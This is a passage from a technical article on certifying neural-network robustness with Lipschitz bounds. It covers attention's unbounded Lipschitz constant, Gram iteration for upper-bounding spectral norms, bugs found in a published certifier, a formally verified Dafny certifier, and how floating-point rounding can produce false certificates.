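LipNeXt uses parts of the design of transformers, the networks behind current language models, but leaves out their central component, attention. According to Brau and colleagues, attention is the only standard layer without a finite Lipschitz constant.

An attention layer takes a list of vectors, called tokens, and replaces each one with a weighted average of all of them. In the standard form, the weight of token j in the average for token i is proportional to the exponential of a dot product between the two. Because the tokens appear both in the weights and in the values being averaged, the output can change faster when the tokens are larger.

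Three one-dimensional tokens, x₁ = 0, x₂ = c and x₃ = −c, are enough to show this. The output for the first token is the average of the three values, with weights proportional to exp(x₁xⱼ). At x₁ = 0, all the weights are ⅓ and the output is 0. If x₁ rises by a small h, the weight on c rises by about hc/3 and the weight on −c falls by the same amount. Together, these changes move the output by 2c²h/3. The first token's own value adds h/3, so the slope is

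(2c² + 1)/3.

This is 1 for c = 1, about 67 for c = 10 and about 6,667 for c = 100. Since c can be arbitrarily large, no finite constant covers all inputs.

If no token exceeds a size R, the constant is finite, but in this example it still grows with the square of R. A bound for a whole transformer would therefore need a limit on token size at every attention layer. Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by using shifts instead of attention to move information between parts of an image.

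### Computing a norm that is never too small

Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping it early can make a certificate false. It may also never reach the norm, however long it runs. For the matrix diag(4, 1), starting from the vector (0, 1) gives an estimate of 1 instead of 4 at every step, because the vector has no component in the direction that the matrix stretches most. A random start makes this unlikely but does not rule it out.

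*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) instead uses Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm alone is much too loose a bound. In the networks that Murray later tested, it overestimated each hidden layer's spectral norm by a factor of 4 to 16, and the product over all layers by 10⁴ to 10¹⁰.

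Gram iteration replaces M with MᵀM, whose spectral norm is the square of the original. Repeating this makes the largest singular value dominate the others. After n steps, taking the Frobenius norm of the result and then its square root n times gives an upper bound on the spectral norm of M. For diag(4, 1), the bound starts at √17 ≈ 4.123. After one step, the matrix is diag(16, 1) and the bound is 4.004. After two steps, the bound is 4.00001. The bound holds after any number of steps, so stopping early weakens the certificate but does not invalidate it.

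Semidefinite programs need a similar check. Solvers stop when the constraints hold to within a small tolerance, so the matrix that should have no negative eigenvalues may have a slightly negative one, and the reported bound may be slightly too small. Any positive weights give a valid weighted product bound, so for that method we can keep the solver's weights, discard its bound and recompute the norms. In network A, the best weights are 1 and 4. If the solver returns 1 and 3.99, the recomputed bound is 5.664, which is valid and slightly larger than the optimal 5.657. For LipSDP, we have to confirm with exact or carefully rounded arithmetic that the matrix has no negative eigenvalues. If it has one, we have to raise the bound or adjust the multipliers.

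### Errors in the certifier

Software bugs can do more damage than small numerical errors. Tobler and colleagues found three flaws in a widely used certifier that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson had released with their 2021 work on globally robust networks. To exploit the first, they repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer of an ordinary MNIST network and doubled those in the last. This rescaling, described in the section on weighted norms, changes neither the function nor the product of the norms. But the certifier mishandled very small weights and computed a constant that was far too low. It reported a certified accuracy of 98.42 percent at radius 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

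The second flaw was that the certifier accepted, at any radius, every input whose class scores were all equal, although the slightest change to such an input can alter the answer. The third was a rounding error that turned the constants of networks with tiny weights into zero.

To rule out such mistakes, Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about the code written in it. The proof covers the calculation of the bounds and the final comparison of scores. The program uses fractions instead of rounded decimals, and when it shortens a number to save time, it adds the resulting error to the bound. The proof assumes a few standard facts about matrices, including that the Frobenius norm is at least the spectral norm.

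The verified certifier is almost as tight as the unverified one. On an MNIST network trained to be globally robust, it certified 95.74 percent of the test images at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76 percent for the unverified certifier. Attacks showed that at most 97.46 percent could be robust, so the simple product bound leaves less than 2 percent of the images undecided for this network. Each certificate takes about 8 milliseconds, but computing the norms is much slower and took tens of hours for the CIFAR-10 network.

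### Rounding inside the network

Even this certifier proves a result only for a network that calculates with exact numbers. Real networks round after every operation, so their output can jump by a small fixed amount between two almost identical inputs, which means they have no finite Lipschitz constant.

Murray searched for false certificates that result from this. For normally trained networks, they appeared only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the usual radii, the search found none in the test images. But someone who controls the weights can create false certificates. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the effect again in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this hardly changes the function, and the Lipschitz bound stays the same because it does not depend on the biases. But near a million, neighbouring 32-bit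 floating-point numbers are 1/16 apart, and the larger rounding errors remain after the subtraction. The altered network still classified 98.33 percent of the test images correctly, and the verified certifier accepted 9,549 of them at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, the search found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. For a CIFAR-10 network altered the same way, it found 370 such cases.

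A larger Lipschitz constant would not solve the problem, because the rounding errors do not shrink as the two inputs get closer. Murray instead subtracts a separate allowance E for rounding, and certifies an input only if

margin − L × radius − E > 0 for every rival class.

E must cover the rounding errors at the input and at every other point in the ball. On MNIST, this allowance lowers certified accuracy only from 95.4 to 95.2 percent. On CIFAR-10, where the inputs are larger relative to the radius, accuracy drops from 36.0 to 17.0 percent. Running the network a second time with 64-bit numbers measures the actual errors at a given input, which raises the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.5 percent. The new method also computes the norms for the CIFAR-10 network in 20 seconds instead of tens of hours, while still guaranteeing upper bounds. Murray verified the underlying theorems by computer, but not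 the program that applies them.

DeepPoly loses more when it accounts for 32-bit rounding. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy falls from 41.3 to 3.0 percent, even under rules that undercount rounding errors. With 16-bit numbers, neither method certifies any images. The largest networks often use 16-bit formats to save time and memory. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in such a format, and a certificate based on exact arithmetic does not strictly apply to a deployed copy if it also runs in 16 bits.
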